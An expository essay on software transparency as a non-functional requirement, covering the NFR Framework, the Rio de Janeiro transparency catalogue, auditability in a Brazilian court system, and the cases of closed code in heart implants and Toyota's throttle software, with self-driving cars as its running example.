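# Software transparency as a requirement, from software engineering to self-driving cars

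## Requirements, transparency and self-driving cars in outline

Software transparency means that people should be able to see the information a program handles and what the program does, how and why. It also means that engineers should plan for this openness from the start, as they do for speed or safety. Requirements engineers in Rio de Janeiro, including Julio Cesar Leite and Claudia Cappelli, developed a definition from about 2007 onward, and in 2018 some of that group argued that self-driving cars need transparency.

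If a self-driving car brakes hard on a clear road and a van runs into the back of it, it is hard to imagine one log entry that would explain the stop to everyone who needs an explanation. The rider wants a brief, immediate answer, mostly to decide whether to stay in the car. A pedestrian at the kerb wants to know whether the car stopped for her and will stay stopped. A regulator cares less about this one stop than about whether the whole fleet does the same. A crash investigator needs an unaltered record of speeds and sensor readings, accurate to a fraction of a second. A court wants to know who pays. *Towards Achieving Trust Through Transparency and Ethics* (Kwan, Cysneiros and Leite, 2021) observes that this is unclear after a collision.

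### What a requirement is

A requirement is a statement of something a system must do or a condition it must meet. Engineers build from it and later check the result against it. Requirements nest inside one another. Leite (2023), in *A Never-Ending Story*, points out that when engineers design a car's brakes, their design becomes the definition for the braking software. Requirements also change, and Leite's main complaint about his own field is that people still treat the requirements document as something to finish before building starts.

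A functional requirement concerns what the software does, and a non-functional requirement concerns how well or in what manner it does it. "The car shall stop for a person in its path" is functional. That it should stop without throwing the rider forward is non-functional, and so is the demand that an investigator should be able to find out afterwards why it stopped. Security, usability and speed are the familiar examples. Chung and Leite (2009), in *On Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering*, quote ten definitions of the term from other writers, which do not agree with one another, and then offer a working definition of their own with the help of a mathematical function:

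f : I → O

Here I stands for the inputs, O for the outputs and f for the operation that turns inputs into outputs. Their example is adding two whole numbers. Almost any question about f, I, O or the relations between them counts as non-functional, such as whether a person can find the addition key on a calculator, whether the sum comes back fast, or whether a programmer can change the function cheaply. They also list who can see the function, the inputs or the output, without naming this item, and a rule about who can see what may serve secrecy as easily as openness. Still, the notation gives a compact way to put the braking question. I is what the sensors picked up, O is the command to the brakes, and the investigator wants to see both, plus enough of f to connect them.

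The line between functional and non-functional requirements is blurred. "Keep a log" describes a function, but a team adopts it to achieve a quality. Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff (2016), in *iStar 2.0 Language Guide*, dropped the distinction from their modelling language because people used it differently in practice. Chung and Leite keep it because they consider software harder to pin down than physical things. They remark that it would be odd to specify as a function that a car must be able to transport people, whereas a software engineer has to work out what the program should do at all. That contrast is less clear for a driverless car, where the driver is also software and somebody has to specify what human drivers did without a specification. Leite reports that industry still overlooks non-functional requirements.

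### The NFR Framework and its graphs

In 1992, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon published the NFR Framework, a method for handling non-functional requirements (NFRs). A book by Chung, Nixon, Eric Yu and Mylopoulos followed in 2000. The Rio group later used the framework's notation to define transparency.

The framework treats a quality as a softgoal, meaning a goal with no sharp test of success. For example, nobody can prove that a system is completely secure. A team can only satisfice such a goal, or meet it to an acceptable degree. The word comes from Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on a solution that is good enough, though possibly not the best. Operationalizations sit below the softgoals and are concrete techniques or design choices that a programmer can put into the system. "Fast response" is a softgoal, and "use an index" is an operationalization of it. The developer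 can also attach claims, which are short written reasons for a choice. A diagram of the softgoals, operationalizations and claims, with links between them, is called a softgoal interdependency graph, or softgoal graph for short.

The framework relies mainly on four links. The definitions below follow Dalpiaz and colleagues, whose language is based on a related framework. The last column shows the effect on the target when the source is in place.

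| Link | What the source provides | Label that the target receives |
|---|---|---|
| make | sufficient evidence that the target is met | satisficed |
| help | weak evidence that the target is met | partly satisficed |
| hurt | weak evidence against it | partly denied |
| break | sufficient evidence against it | denied |

Writers differ a little on what the strength of a link measures. Dalpiaz and colleagues use it for the amount of evidence, while Chung and Leite use it for the developer's confidence that one thing fully or partially satisfices another. Kwan and colleagues reserve "make" for a technique that is enough by itself. The difference matters because a log that certainly helps a little and a log that might help a great deal can end up with the same type of link. Kwan and colleagues add a weaker pair of links for cases where the literature seems unsure.

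The developer accepts or rejects the techniques at the bottom of the graph, and each decision becomes a label that passes up the links. In the simplest version, a positive link passes the label on unchanged and a negative link reverses it. Chung, Nixon, Yu and Mylopoulos work through a credit-card system in *The NFR Framework in Action*, the second chapter of their book. Storing account records uncompressed makes the system respond faster but takes up more disk, so this choice satisfices the softgoal for response time and denies the one for space. An index also improves response time, but a security check on every access worsens it. With two contributions in favour and one against, the developer has to decide. She has already recorded the claim that an optimized check will not slow the system much, so she marks response time as satisficed. The design keeps the uncompressed format even though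 the softgoal for space stays denied.

The same steps work for the car that braked. Put two softgoals at the top of a small graph:

- auditability, meaning that a qualified outsider can check what the car did;
- privacy, for the riders and for everyone whom the cameras film.

One operationalization goes below them, a log of every driving decision and the camera images behind it. *Conceitos e Apoio Tecnológico*, a chapter of a thesis from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, provides a precedent by giving a log a help link to the softgoal of tracing data while the program runs. In the car's graph, the log likewise has a help link to auditability. A "make" link would be too strong because the log may have gaps and the company may refuse to open it. The log also hurts privacy.

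The developer decides to keep the log, so its label is "satisficed". Auditability then becomes partly satisficed through the help link, and privacy becomes partly denied through the hurt link. If she had rejected the log, auditability would have been partly denied and privacy partly satisficed.

She may try to reduce the conflict by adding a fourth node, for deleting the images after thirty days. This helps privacy but hurts auditability, because an investigator who arrives on day 31 finds times and speeds but no pictures. Each softgoal now has one weak piece of evidence for it and one against, and the rules cannot settle either. Horkoff and Yu (2009), in *Evaluating Goal Achievement in Enterprise Modeling*, set out which cases a procedure can settle on its own, for instance when all the evidence points one way and at least one piece is sufficient. For mixed evidence like this, they ask for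 human judgement. Tran and Chung (1999), in *A CASE Tool for the Non-Functional Requirements Framework*, describe a combined effect as being as strong as its weakest link, which is more pessimistic than Horkoff and Yu's view that evidence roughly accumulates. In either case, the developer makes the final decision. She might write the claim "investigators nearly always ask within two weeks" and mark auditability as satisficed, though nothing in the graph tests whether that claim is true.

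This is the main weakness of the method. Letier and van Lamsweerde, who work on requirements at Louvain, object that frameworks for comparing design options generally lead to "limited conclusions", because the goals are too vague to measure and the rules for passing effects along the links are lacking. They propose specifying partial degrees of satisfaction instead. For the log, a target might be "an outsider can establish the cause of 95 hard stops in 100" (the figure is invented), which a test could refute. Horkoff and Yu argue that goals such as privacy are hard to define precisely and that early models are sketches, so a procedure that makes people stop and discuss is more useful than an automatic verdict. Both positions seem right, but at different stages, since a sketch is enough when a team is still finding out what it wants but much less useful to a regulator who has to pass or fail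 a car.

Size is another concern. A reader can keep four nodes in mind, but Horkoff and Yu's case study of a youth counselling service had 63 actors and 405 potentially relevant dependencies between them. *The NFR Framework in Action* explicitly makes no claim that large graphs for large systems are easy to handle.

The graph is reliable as a record of design decisions. If a team maintains it, Chung and Leite argue, the engineers can later explain why each technique is in the system, because the graph links every operationalization to the quality it was meant to serve. This is a modest kind of transparency. Engineers can use the graph to explain why the designers gave the car a log or tuned it to brake early, but they need the log itself to explain why the car braked on a particular afternoon.

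### Three meanings of "transparent"

Computing uses the word "transparent" in at least three ways, and two of them are close to opposites.

In one sense, a mechanism is transparent when the user does not notice it. Engineers use the term location transparency, for example, when a user can open a file stored in another building as if it were on her own machine. The word can have this sense even in writing about the NFR Framework. Tran and Chung refer to the "transparent sharing of resources" between computers in a network, and although they do not define the phrase, they most likely mean sharing that the user need not think about. A car whose software took over from the human without anyone noticing would also be transparent in this sense, but it would make an investigator's work very difficult.

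In another sense, a program is transparent when people can look into it and find out what it does and what information it uses. Requirements engineers use the term "software transparency" in this sense, which is the subject here. It is also the ordinary political sense, as in "transparent government".

The remaining use of "transparency" concerns the software supply chain. Most programs contain parts that other people wrote, and a software bill of materials lists those parts, usually with their versions and suppliers. When a flaw is reported in a common component, a carmaker with such a list can check whether its vehicles contain that component. This is also a form of openness, but a narrow one, because even a complete list of the parts in the braking software would not show why the car braked.

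### How much the car drives, and how it decides

After a hard stop, the first thing to establish is often who or what was driving. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for vehicles, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed over a stretch of road. At level 2 it handles both, and the human has to watch the road the whole time.

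The big change comes at level 3, where the system does the entire driving task within stated conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The human may look away but must take over when the system signals. At level 4 no human has to stand by, because the system can bring the car to a safe state when something fails or the conditions no longer hold. A driverless taxi that serves part of a city is level 4. A level 5 system would do the same anywhere, and in any conditions, that a competent human could drive. The term "automated driving system" covers levels 3 to 5.

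The levels describe a feature while it is switched on, so a car can pass through several of them in one trip, which complicates the braking question. At level 2, the answer may simply be that the human pressed the pedal. At level 3, it may depend on whether the system had already asked the human to take over, and how long before.

The levels don't specify how the system reaches its decisions, and designs differ a great deal. A modular driving system consists of separate parts that pass readable data to each other. The perception part turns camera, radar or laser readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Another part predicts where those objects will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. For the hard stop, the record of the data passed between the parts might show an object classed as a pedestrian 14 metres ahead, a prediction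 that it would step into the lane, and a plan to stop. If the object was in fact a plastic bag, the investigator can see that perception went wrong and that the planner responded sensibly to bad information.

In a learned driving system, a neural network trained on driving data does most or all of the processing between sensor input and motion. It takes in camera images and puts out a path or a brake command. It computes these through a great many numbers to which no engineer assigned a meaning, and people cannot simply read a reason from them. The company can still log the images and the command, which are the I and the O of Chung and Leite's function, but the list of objects, the prediction and the separate plan may not exist.

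The two designs overlap in practice. The perception part of a modular system is usually a neural network, so its record can show that the car mistook the bag for a pedestrian without showing what about the bag caused the mistake. Engineers can also train a learned system to output a map of the objects around it along with its path. The map is useful to an investigator only if the network's decision to brake depended on it.

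## Transparency defined as a software requirement, 2007 to 2012

Transparency was an established idea in politics and business well before software engineers took it up. Freedom-of-information laws gave citizens a right to request government records, and in the United States the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made companies disclose more to investors. Leite (2009) started from this tradition in *Software Transparency*, a short paper for a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. He argued that citizens need a right to know to take a full part in society, and that shareholders, regulators and auditors have narrower needs for information. But once an office keeps its records in a database, much of its procedure is also written into a program. Leite observed that the more open societies already published government information routinely, but seldom opened the programs that processed it to citizens.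 He expected the public to demand access to both the information and the programs.

A year later, Leite published a longer article with the same title, under his full surname. *Software Transparency* (do Prado Leite and Cappelli, 2010) argues that people can only have an informed debate about a public service if they can evaluate the processes behind it. Leite still prefers the word "citizen" in his later writing, because transparency should reach everyone with a stake in the software. The word is a sensible choice for self-driving cars, since a pedestrian in front of one is not its user but has good reason to ask what it is doing.

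### A definition in two parts

In a 2008 workshop paper, Leite and Cappelli set two conditions for transparent software. It must make the information it handles transparent, which they call information transparency. It must also be transparent itself, meaning it "informs about itself, how it works, what it does and why", which they call process transparency.

A program can provide one kind of transparency without the other. If a benefits office's website shows a claimant every figure on her file but not how the program arrived at a refusal, she has only information transparency. If the office published its rules but kept her file closed, she would have only process transparency. For the car that braked on a clear road, information transparency covers the sensor readings and the brake command, while process transparency covers how the software got from the readings to the command.

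This definition doesn't settle much, because it defines "transparent" using the same word. Leite concedes in the Dagstuhl paper that the concept is fuzzy. He considers the group's key achievement to be the decision to treat transparency as a softgoal. Engineers can then identify better-known qualities that help make a program transparent and work on those, without having to prove that the program is transparent.

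### How the group built its catalogue

In *Transparência*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis, Cappelli (2009) describes how she assembled the qualities. She began with a systematic review of how different fields define transparency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) linked it to information that is complete, objective, reliable, relevant and easy to find and understand. A writer on communication defined it as the complete opening of an organisation's channels to the public. She also found the computing sense, in which a transparent program is one that nobody notices, and set it aside as the opposite of what she was looking for.

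Most of the phrases she collected concerned the quality of information, so she turned to research on databases and information quality. She found many definitions there but hardly any formal structure for organising them. She took that structure from the NFR Framework, along with a long list of quality terms to match against her phrases.

In her first graph, from 2007, she sorted the qualities into four groups by similarity of meaning. Under auditability, for example, she put the abilities to verify, validate, trace, control and explain, because an analytical examination seems to need all of them. She then took the list to seven requirements researchers at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. Each separately marked which qualities to accept and how to group them, and the majority decided. They added a fifth group, understandability, and replaced "visibility" with "disclosure",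 which they thought broader. They also agreed that each quality should appear in only one place.

In 2008 Cappelli sent questionnaires to two more sets of researchers, members of an international working group on requirements and participants in a workshop on goal modelling. Most accepted the five groups but proposed changes to the qualities inside them. The last additions came from *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil about disclosure policies such as restaurant hygiene rules and food labels. Two of the book's criteria were missing from the graph: whether people can compare the information with a set standard, and whether it is up to date. The Rio researchers voted unanimously to include both.

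The table lists the qualities, translated from Portuguese, as they stood after the seven researchers voted. It then lists the later changes.

| Group | What it asks for | Qualities in the second version | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | people can reach it | portability, operability, availability, disclosure, performance | operability and performance move to usability |
| Usability | people can use it easily | uniformity, intuitiveness, simplicity, friendliness, comprehensibility | gains operability and performance |
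| Informativeness | the information is good | clarity, accuracy, completeness, correctness, consistency, integrity | gains comparability and being up to date |
| Understandability | people can understand it | composition, conciseness, divisibility, dependence, adaptability, extensibility | loses extensibility, as a synonym of adaptability |
| Auditability | people can examine it | explanation, traceability, verifiability, validity, controllability | none |

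These changes explain most of the different totals in print. The second version has 27 qualities. Removing extensibility leaves 26, and the two additions from *Full Disclosure* bring the total to 28, the number of softgoals that Serrano, a doctoral student in the Rio group, counted as open to operationalization in 2011. The total of 33 in a 2025 paper on the catalogue includes the five groups, and Leite gives the same sum. Leite also reports 27 leaves in four clusters in the Dagstuhl paper, which these changes don't explain. Cappelli's version with 27 leaves has five groups, and only her first had four, so he probably combined numbers from two drafts.

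The names also differ between languages. Leite lists accountability and dependability among the 27 leaves. The nearest Portuguese terms in Cappelli's list are *explicação* (explanation) and *dependência* (dependence). Explanation is close to accountability, but dependence between a program's parts is different from dependability.

After the 2008 survey, Cappelli also changed how the catalogue linked the qualities to transparency. She had used "and" links, which would mean that a program needs every quality. Respondents objected that nobody could claim the list was sufficient, so she changed the links to "help". Leite later stressed that a softgoal benefits from such a contribution without depending on it. The new links better reflect what the group knew, but they also make the catalogue easy to satisfy in part. A carmaker could give its app a simple, uniform and friendly screen, offer nothing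 to an investigator, and still reasonably claim that it had helped transparency.

Cappelli offers a partial remedy by arranging the five groups as steps, with accessibility at the bottom and auditability at the top. People can't check a process they don't understand. To understand it, they need correct and complete information in a usable form, which they must first be able to get. She compares the steps to the maturity models that companies use to grade their software development, though she doesn't require an organisation to complete one step before starting the next. For the car, the steps would rule out the friendly screen as a substitute for an open log. However, she had organisations and their processes in mind, and she doesn't specify how much of each quality is enough.

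### From a quality to a design decision

A programmer can't build "validity" directly. The group first tried attaching ready-made operationalizations to each quality, but this gave engineers a fixed list of options and proved counterproductive. They then switched to questions, following goal-question-metric, a method in which an engineer states a goal, asks questions about it and picks measurements to answer them. In the Rio version, the answers lead to operationalizations.

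*Conceitos e Apoio Tecnológico*, from Serrano's thesis, gives the questions for validity. The first operationalization under validity is to identify means of validation, and it has five questions: whether the team has found a way to confirm the conditions at the start, the conditions at the end, the functional requirements and the non-functional requirements, and whether it has identified its sources of information. Each "no" suggests something to build. For example, a team working on the braking car might notice that it has no way to confirm what the car did after the stop, and decide to record the car's speed and position for another minute.

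People can disagree about the answers, and Serrano addresses this problem in a later chapter of the thesis, *Argumentação sobre Requisitos de Transparência*. Serrano borrows a distinction between absolute validity, where the requirements capture exactly what people need, and relative validity, where the people involved agree on the requirements. Serrano aims for relative validity because a team can reach it in practice.

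The example in the chapter is Lattes-Scholar, a web service that finds a researcher's CV in a Brazilian government database and sorts the publications by number of citations. In the first design, the user searches by name. One participant objects, with the question about information sources in hand, that two researchers may share a name and the user can't tell whose CV has come up. The objection goes into a graph as an attack on the task "search by name". An algorithm then labels the graph. It accepts every item that nobody attacks, lets a stated preference override an attack, and rejects whatever remains under attack. The design passes only if all its parts pass:

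acceptable(design) = acceptable(goal) and acceptable(link) and acceptable(task)

Here the goal and its link to the task survive but the task doesn't, so the algorithm rejects the design. A second participant proposes letting the user enter the web address of the right CV. A third replies that the service gives no help in finding the address, so the proposal fails a question under simplicity about whether people can manage without outside resources. A fourth suggests a pop-up window for searching the database. The two proposals exclude each other, so the participants vote, and the winning proposal goes into the requirements.

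The procedure leaves a good record of who objected to what and why the design changed. Its weakness is that validity is relative, so a group can agree on a design that outsiders would find opaque. Serrano also allows some participants' votes to count more if those participants matter more to the question. For a car, the result could depend heavily on whether the pedestrian has a vote and how much it counts.

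### Auditability in a Brazilian court

The fullest worked example of the auditability group came some years later, from a system for assigning lawsuits to judges. Brazil's Superior Labor Court has 27 judges, called ministers, and the law requires a random draw when several of them could hear a case. Exceptions include cases where a judge has a legal impediment and cases connected to an earlier one. The court already used software to assign cases, but its public website showed little more than a line stating that a case had been assigned by draw to a certain judge on a certain date.

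In *Towards Auditability Requirements Specification Using an Agent-Based Approach*, de Albuquerque, Nunes and colleagues (2020) designed LawDisTrA, a system of software agents, which are programs that each play a role and exchange messages. Some agents represent the offices that register cases, one represents each judge, and one represents the official who assigns the cases.

For the five qualities under auditability, the team turned the catalogue's general operationalizations into specific ones. Traceability in the catalogue involves identifying when a change happens, who is responsible and why. In LawDisTrA, every agent must therefore record the date, actors, place, case status and justification for each change it makes. Traceability also involves identifying the activities before and after each step, so every agent must record which agent activated it, with what input, and which one it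 activates next. The team put the four rules for assigning cases into a separate rule engine, while the court's own system kept them in procedures stored in the database.

They ran LawDisTrA on 309,332 real lawsuits, slightly more than the court receives in a year. It assigned them in just under 29 hours on a 2011 laptop and wrote 27,574,903 log records, or about 89 per case. About 95% of the cases went through the ordinary draw. (The published counts for the four rules add up to exactly 10,000 too few, almost certainly because of a misprint, since the percentages fit the full total.)

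A visitor to the audit page could follow one of these cases through 93 records. The registering agent reports a case that needs a judge. The assigning agent records the case's type, finds no related case and lists eight panels that could take it. It queries the judges' agents, and one agent reports an impediment. The ordinary rule applies, and the draw selects the sixth panel, then one of its judges. The registering agent then updates the court's database.

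This convincingly shows that "auditability" can lead to specific lines of code, but it is weaker evidence that people can audit the result. De Albuquerque and colleagues themselves rated how well the system met each operationalization, and they describe no trial in which a lawyer or litigant tried to find a mistake. They acknowledge that their evaluation could be more formal and that it covers only two of the five groups. The log also has a gap where a suspicious litigant would look first, because an entry stating that the draw selected the sixth panel doesn't prove that the draw was fair. To check that, an outsider would need a way to repeat the draw, for instance from a starting number that the court had committed to in advance.

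### Attaching the model to the program

Many programs keep logs, which record "what it does" reasonably well. The "why" in process transparency is harder to provide. John Mylopoulos, co-author of the NFR Framework, remarked to Leite that a program can't be transparent unless engineers attach its requirements model to it. The code of the braking software might show that the car stops for any object within a certain distance, but only a record of the design decisions, such as a softgoal graph, would show that the designers had accepted some needless stops to protect pedestrians. Leite adds that every program has requirements, but that they are implicit when only the code survives.

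Leite immediately recognised a difficulty raised by Mylopoulos's remark. An attached model explains the program only if the running code does what the model prescribes, and a bug, a late change or a deliberate deception can make the two differ. He pointed out that Mylopoulos had called the attachment necessary, which doesn't make it sufficient. One answer is a monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the software meets its requirements. But even with a reliable monitor, somebody has to present the process to citizens, and Leite thought the right presentation would depend on how curious each citizen was. Some would want to read the source code or see certified evidence that the machine was executing it as described, though he doesn't say who would certify it.

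Serrano tried to bring code closer to the requirements models by building programs from the same concepts. *Conceitos e Apoio Tecnológico* describes a framework for this, JADEX, in which a programmer declares an agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it can use to reach them. A goal in the requirements model then reappears as a goal in the program, which makes it easier to find the code meant to meet a requirement. Each plan is ordinary Java code, though, and a plan for the goal "retrieve the right researcher" can retrieve the wrong one, so someone still has to test whether the code meets the requirement.

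### The conflict with security

Transparency can also help people with bad intentions. *Transparency versus security* (Cappelli, Cunha and colleagues, 2010) uses elections as its example of the conflict between the two qualities. If the authorities publish the program that counts the votes, experts can check it, but attackers can study it for weaknesses. Detailed records of individual ballots would make a recount more convincing but could expose how people voted.

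Cappelli, Cunha and colleagues propose analysing such conflicts early, while designers can still make an informed choice. They combine the NFR Framework with Personal Construct Theory, which the psychologist George Kelly published in 1955. Kelly held that each person makes sense of the world through a personal set of contrasts, such as safe and risky. An analyst can identify these contrasts by asking how things are alike or different, and can use the same method on requirements to find out where people think two qualities conflict.

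This extra step is useful because the catalogue alone wouldn't reveal the conflict. Its 28 qualities include integrity, but not privacy or security as a whole. An engineer who worked through the questions for all 28 would find many reasons to record and publish information, but would have to learn from other sources how the records might harm security or privacy.

### Rebuilding the catalogue with ChatGPT

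Portugal, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs on Supporting the Elicitation of Knowledge for NFR Catalogs*, returned to the question of what belongs in the catalogue. The four experienced requirements researchers, including Leite, acted as their own test subjects. Each asked ChatGPT about 15 questions on transparency and then requested a complete softgoal graph, first using ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 and again using ChatGPT-4o in 2025. They compared the graphs with the existing catalogue of 33 softgoals, which they treated as the correct answer.

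They used three standard measures. Recall is the share of the catalogue's softgoals that the new graph contains, and precision is the share of the new graph's softgoals that are in the catalogue. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The results depended heavily on the participant. In 2025, one participant obtained a graph with perfect precision and only one omission, for an F1 of 98.5%. Another's graph missed 28 of the 33 softgoals and had a precision of 29.4%. Its F1 was 20%, slightly below the 25% that the same person had reached the year before with the older model. A third participant had high recall in both years (87% and 84%), but the graphs contained 81 and 54 softgoals, many of which were not in the catalogue. The fourth participant's F1 stayed around 80%.

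The participant with the lowest scores was one of the two who rated themselves highest on both softgoal graphs and transparency, so lack of knowledge probably wasn't the cause. This person was also the only one who asked direct questions without giving ChatGPT examples or context. Portugal and colleagues suggest that this made ChatGPT less likely to reproduce the existing structure, and all four participants noticed that it tended to follow the framing of a question. The graph that scored 98.5% may therefore owe much to its author's prompts. The catalogue had also been in print for over a decade, so it may have been in ChatGPT's training data. Either possibility would make the score weak as independent confirmation that these are the right 33 softgoals, and Portugal and colleagues warn that the overlap can give a false impression of validation. The low score is also hard to interpret, because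 a graph that differs from the catalogue may be wrong or may contain something the catalogue lacks.

To find out which it was, two of the four reviewed the new suggestions. They rejected "inclusivity" and "customization" under accessibility because the catalogue defines accessibility as being able to reach something, whether or not one can use it. They reasonably classed logging, documentation and error handling as operationalizations. They called security orthogonal to transparency, meaning that the two are correlated but security doesn't contribute directly to transparency.

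They couldn't settle other items. One thought that relevance does not necessarily make a text more informative, while the other thought it might help readers get the information that concerns them. They discussed whether dependability, which Leite had listed in 2009 as one of the leaves that define transparency, contributes to auditability or is something that an audit assesses. Although many people who write about AI would put explainability at the centre of transparency, the two moved it out of the qualities under understandability, treating it as either an operationalization or a part of some other softgoal.

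Portugal and colleagues admit that four participants are too few to generalise from, but argue that few people know the subject. That is probably true, and the same shortage of experts affects the catalogue. Seven researchers at one university settled its main structure by majority vote, and two further sets of researchers amended it by questionnaire. In 2025, four researchers, at least two of whom had helped to build the catalogue, used it as the standard for judging a machine's answers. The catalogue draws on wide reading and has been sound enough for other teams to build on. But if a carmaker disputed one of the 28 qualities, the group could cite only the votes for it, and no measurement of how people fare with a program that lacks it.

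## Hidden code in devices and cars, and the first tests of openness, 2010 to 2018

While the Rio group was settling its catalogue by reading and voting, other people were arguing about programs that they depended on and could not inspect. Three of these arguments, over heart implants, Toyota's throttles and Volkswagen's diesel engines, became public, and the facts came out by a different route in each. Meanwhile, researchers in Auckland and Bournemouth began to test the idea of transparency with actual readers.

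### Heart implants

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) monitors a patient's heart and uses software to decide when a dangerous rhythm requires an electric shock. In *Killed by Code*, Sandler, Ohrstrom and colleagues (2010) objected that neither patients nor their doctors could read this software or test its security, because it belonged to the manufacturer. They wrote for the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to developers of free and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change.

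The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves such devices before sale. According to Sandler and colleagues, the agency was unlikely to look at the code unless a model already implanted in patients kept failing or the manufacturer recalled it. Mostly it checked that companies followed their own written procedures. In April 2010, however, the FDA began letting makers of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient, submit their code to its experts before approval. It had received about 56,000 reports of pump problems in five years. One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, which could turn a dose of 10 into a dose of 100.

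Sandler and colleagues had no access to any implant's code, so they relied on indirect evidence. They counted 23 recalls in the FDA's most serious class in the first half of 2010 and attributed at least six of them to software. The FDA's notices never listed software as the reason, so they compared the reported failures with those a coding error would cause. The result is a reasonable guess, and outsiders could hardly do better. They also cite Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn, who reviewed 15 years of recall reports and found that 383 of 2,792 quality problems involved software. Wallace and Kuhn judged that basic testing would have caught 98% of the software failures they analysed, which supports better testing by manufacturers at least as much as it supports publishing the code.

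In 2008 researchers led by Kevin Fu used cheap radio equipment to work out part of the protocol that a 2003 implantable defibrillator used to communicate with a doctor's programming device. From a short distance they read private medical data, changed the treatment settings and turned off the life-saving shock. They could also make the device deliver a shock strong enough to cause a deadly heart rhythm. They worked from the radio signals, so keeping the source code secret did not prevent these attacks.

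Sandler and colleagues conclude that secrecy mostly hampers the people who would repair a flaw. They cite figures from Veracode, a company that tests programs for security weaknesses. In its sample, open-source programs had almost as many vulnerabilities as proprietary ones when submitted, but their developers fixed them in 36 days on average, compared with 82 days for commercial programs. These figures partly address the worry that openness helps attackers, though it is uncertain how far they apply to implants. Companies and government agencies had volunteered the programs in the sample, and few people might read a pacemaker's code. A flaw in an implant may also be much harder to patch.

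The death of Joshua Oukrop in 2005 had already drawn public attention to the industry. He was 21 when his ICD short-circuited and failed to give the shock he needed. His doctor, Robert Hauser, discovered that the manufacturer, Guidant, had known about the flaw since 2002. The company had received 25 reports of failures in that model. It changed its manufacturing to correct the problem but kept selling units it had already made, and told neither doctors nor patients. The FDA received two reports of the same defect in 2004 and didn't publish them either. Guidant argued that the risk of infection from an operation to replace the device was a greater danger than the defect. Hauser answered that patients have a right to know about a risk of death, however low.

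Oukrop's doctor needed the 25 failure reports. Published source code would probably not have helped Oukrop, because a short circuit is an electrical fault. *Killed by Code* uses the case to argue for open code, but the case better supports a duty to disclose failures, whatever their cause.

Sandler and colleagues asked the FDA to make manufacturers publish the code of life-critical implants. They wanted at least a repository that would preserve the code if, for example, a manufacturer went bankrupt. They considered this urgent because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that a patient could not claim damages in a state court from the maker of an FDA-approved device. The ruling also made it harder for patients to get the code examined, since they lost the chance, which Toyota's customers still had, to sue and have a court order the company to show its code to their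 experts.

### Two readings of Toyota's code

From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer controlled a motor that opened the throttle. Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own, and several outside engineers proposed ways the electronics might have caused this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, asked NASA's engineers to investigate. They published their findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

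The engineers had unrestricted access to the design and the source code, but agreed not to take any code or design documents away. From mid-April to mid-August 2010 they worked in a Toyota building in Torrance, California, and from June also in the offices of a law firm in San Jose. Toyota supplied the computers and a rough translation system for the Japanese documents, and flew in specialists on the throttle, the brakes and the cruise control. NASA submitted more than 100 requests for information. Each evening Toyota's engineers in Torrance sent new requests to Japan, where colleagues could work on them during the Californian night. NASA encrypted its analysis tools and interim results because they were on Toyota's machines.

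The program had more than 280,000 lines, so the engineers needed several methods to examine it:

- They ran static analysis tools, which search the code for suspicious patterns without running it. They used three such tools as well as a strict compiler, because in their experience different tools produce warnings with remarkably little overlap.
- They used model checking, in which a tool explores every possible sequence of steps in a simplified model of the program. This can expose rare combinations that ordinary tests miss.
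- They built simulations of the throttle, pedal and cruise-control functions and compared them with real cars. The simulations also let the software specialists explain the program to the rest of the NASA team without showing them the code.

The engineers were looking for a fault that met four conditions. It had to have a possible cause. It had to last long enough to match what drivers described, even though the program refreshed most of its data at least every 16 milliseconds. It had to open the throttle, and do so without setting an error code or triggering a safety mode, such as the "limp home" mode that restricts the throttle. They found no software fault that met all four.

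NASA did find a hardware fault in a pedal from a car whose owner had complained. A tin whisker, a fine metal crystal that can grow on a tin-plated surface, had caused a short circuit between the two pedal sensors. NASA reproduced the short circuit in a 2005 Camry. If the fault arose while someone was driving, the car set an error code and went into limp-home mode. If it arose while the car was off and the driver then started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, the car set no code. Pressing the pedal slowly then made the car jumpy and could take it to full throttle. Releasing the pedal always closed the throttle, however, so this fault alone could not explain a runaway car. Combined with a specific second fault, it might do so in theory, but NASA found no sign of this pattern in the warranty records.

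The car kept little evidence of what its software had done. Neither the car nor the diagnostic tools could capture the state of the software just before an incident. The government required error codes for emissions control, not for safety-critical faults. In the whisker test, disconnecting the battery erased the error code, which did not return even though the short circuit was still there. So although NASA's engineers could read the whole program, they could not reconstruct what it had done in a particular driver's car.

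With the tools they used, they found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself, and they considered the electronics an unlikely cause of the serious incidents. They added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release stayed fairly close to this, stating that NASA and NHTSA had "identified no electronic cause" of dangerous incidents. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood dropped the qualification. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as announcing, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

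Outsiders had trouble checking either version. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. During the investigation, a small group had access to Toyota's code for four months, and everyone else had to rely on that group's account.

Software experts for plaintiffs suing Toyota also got to read the code through the courts. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, one of them testified that defects in the Camry's throttle software could cause unintended acceleration. An Oklahoma jury found against Toyota in 2013.

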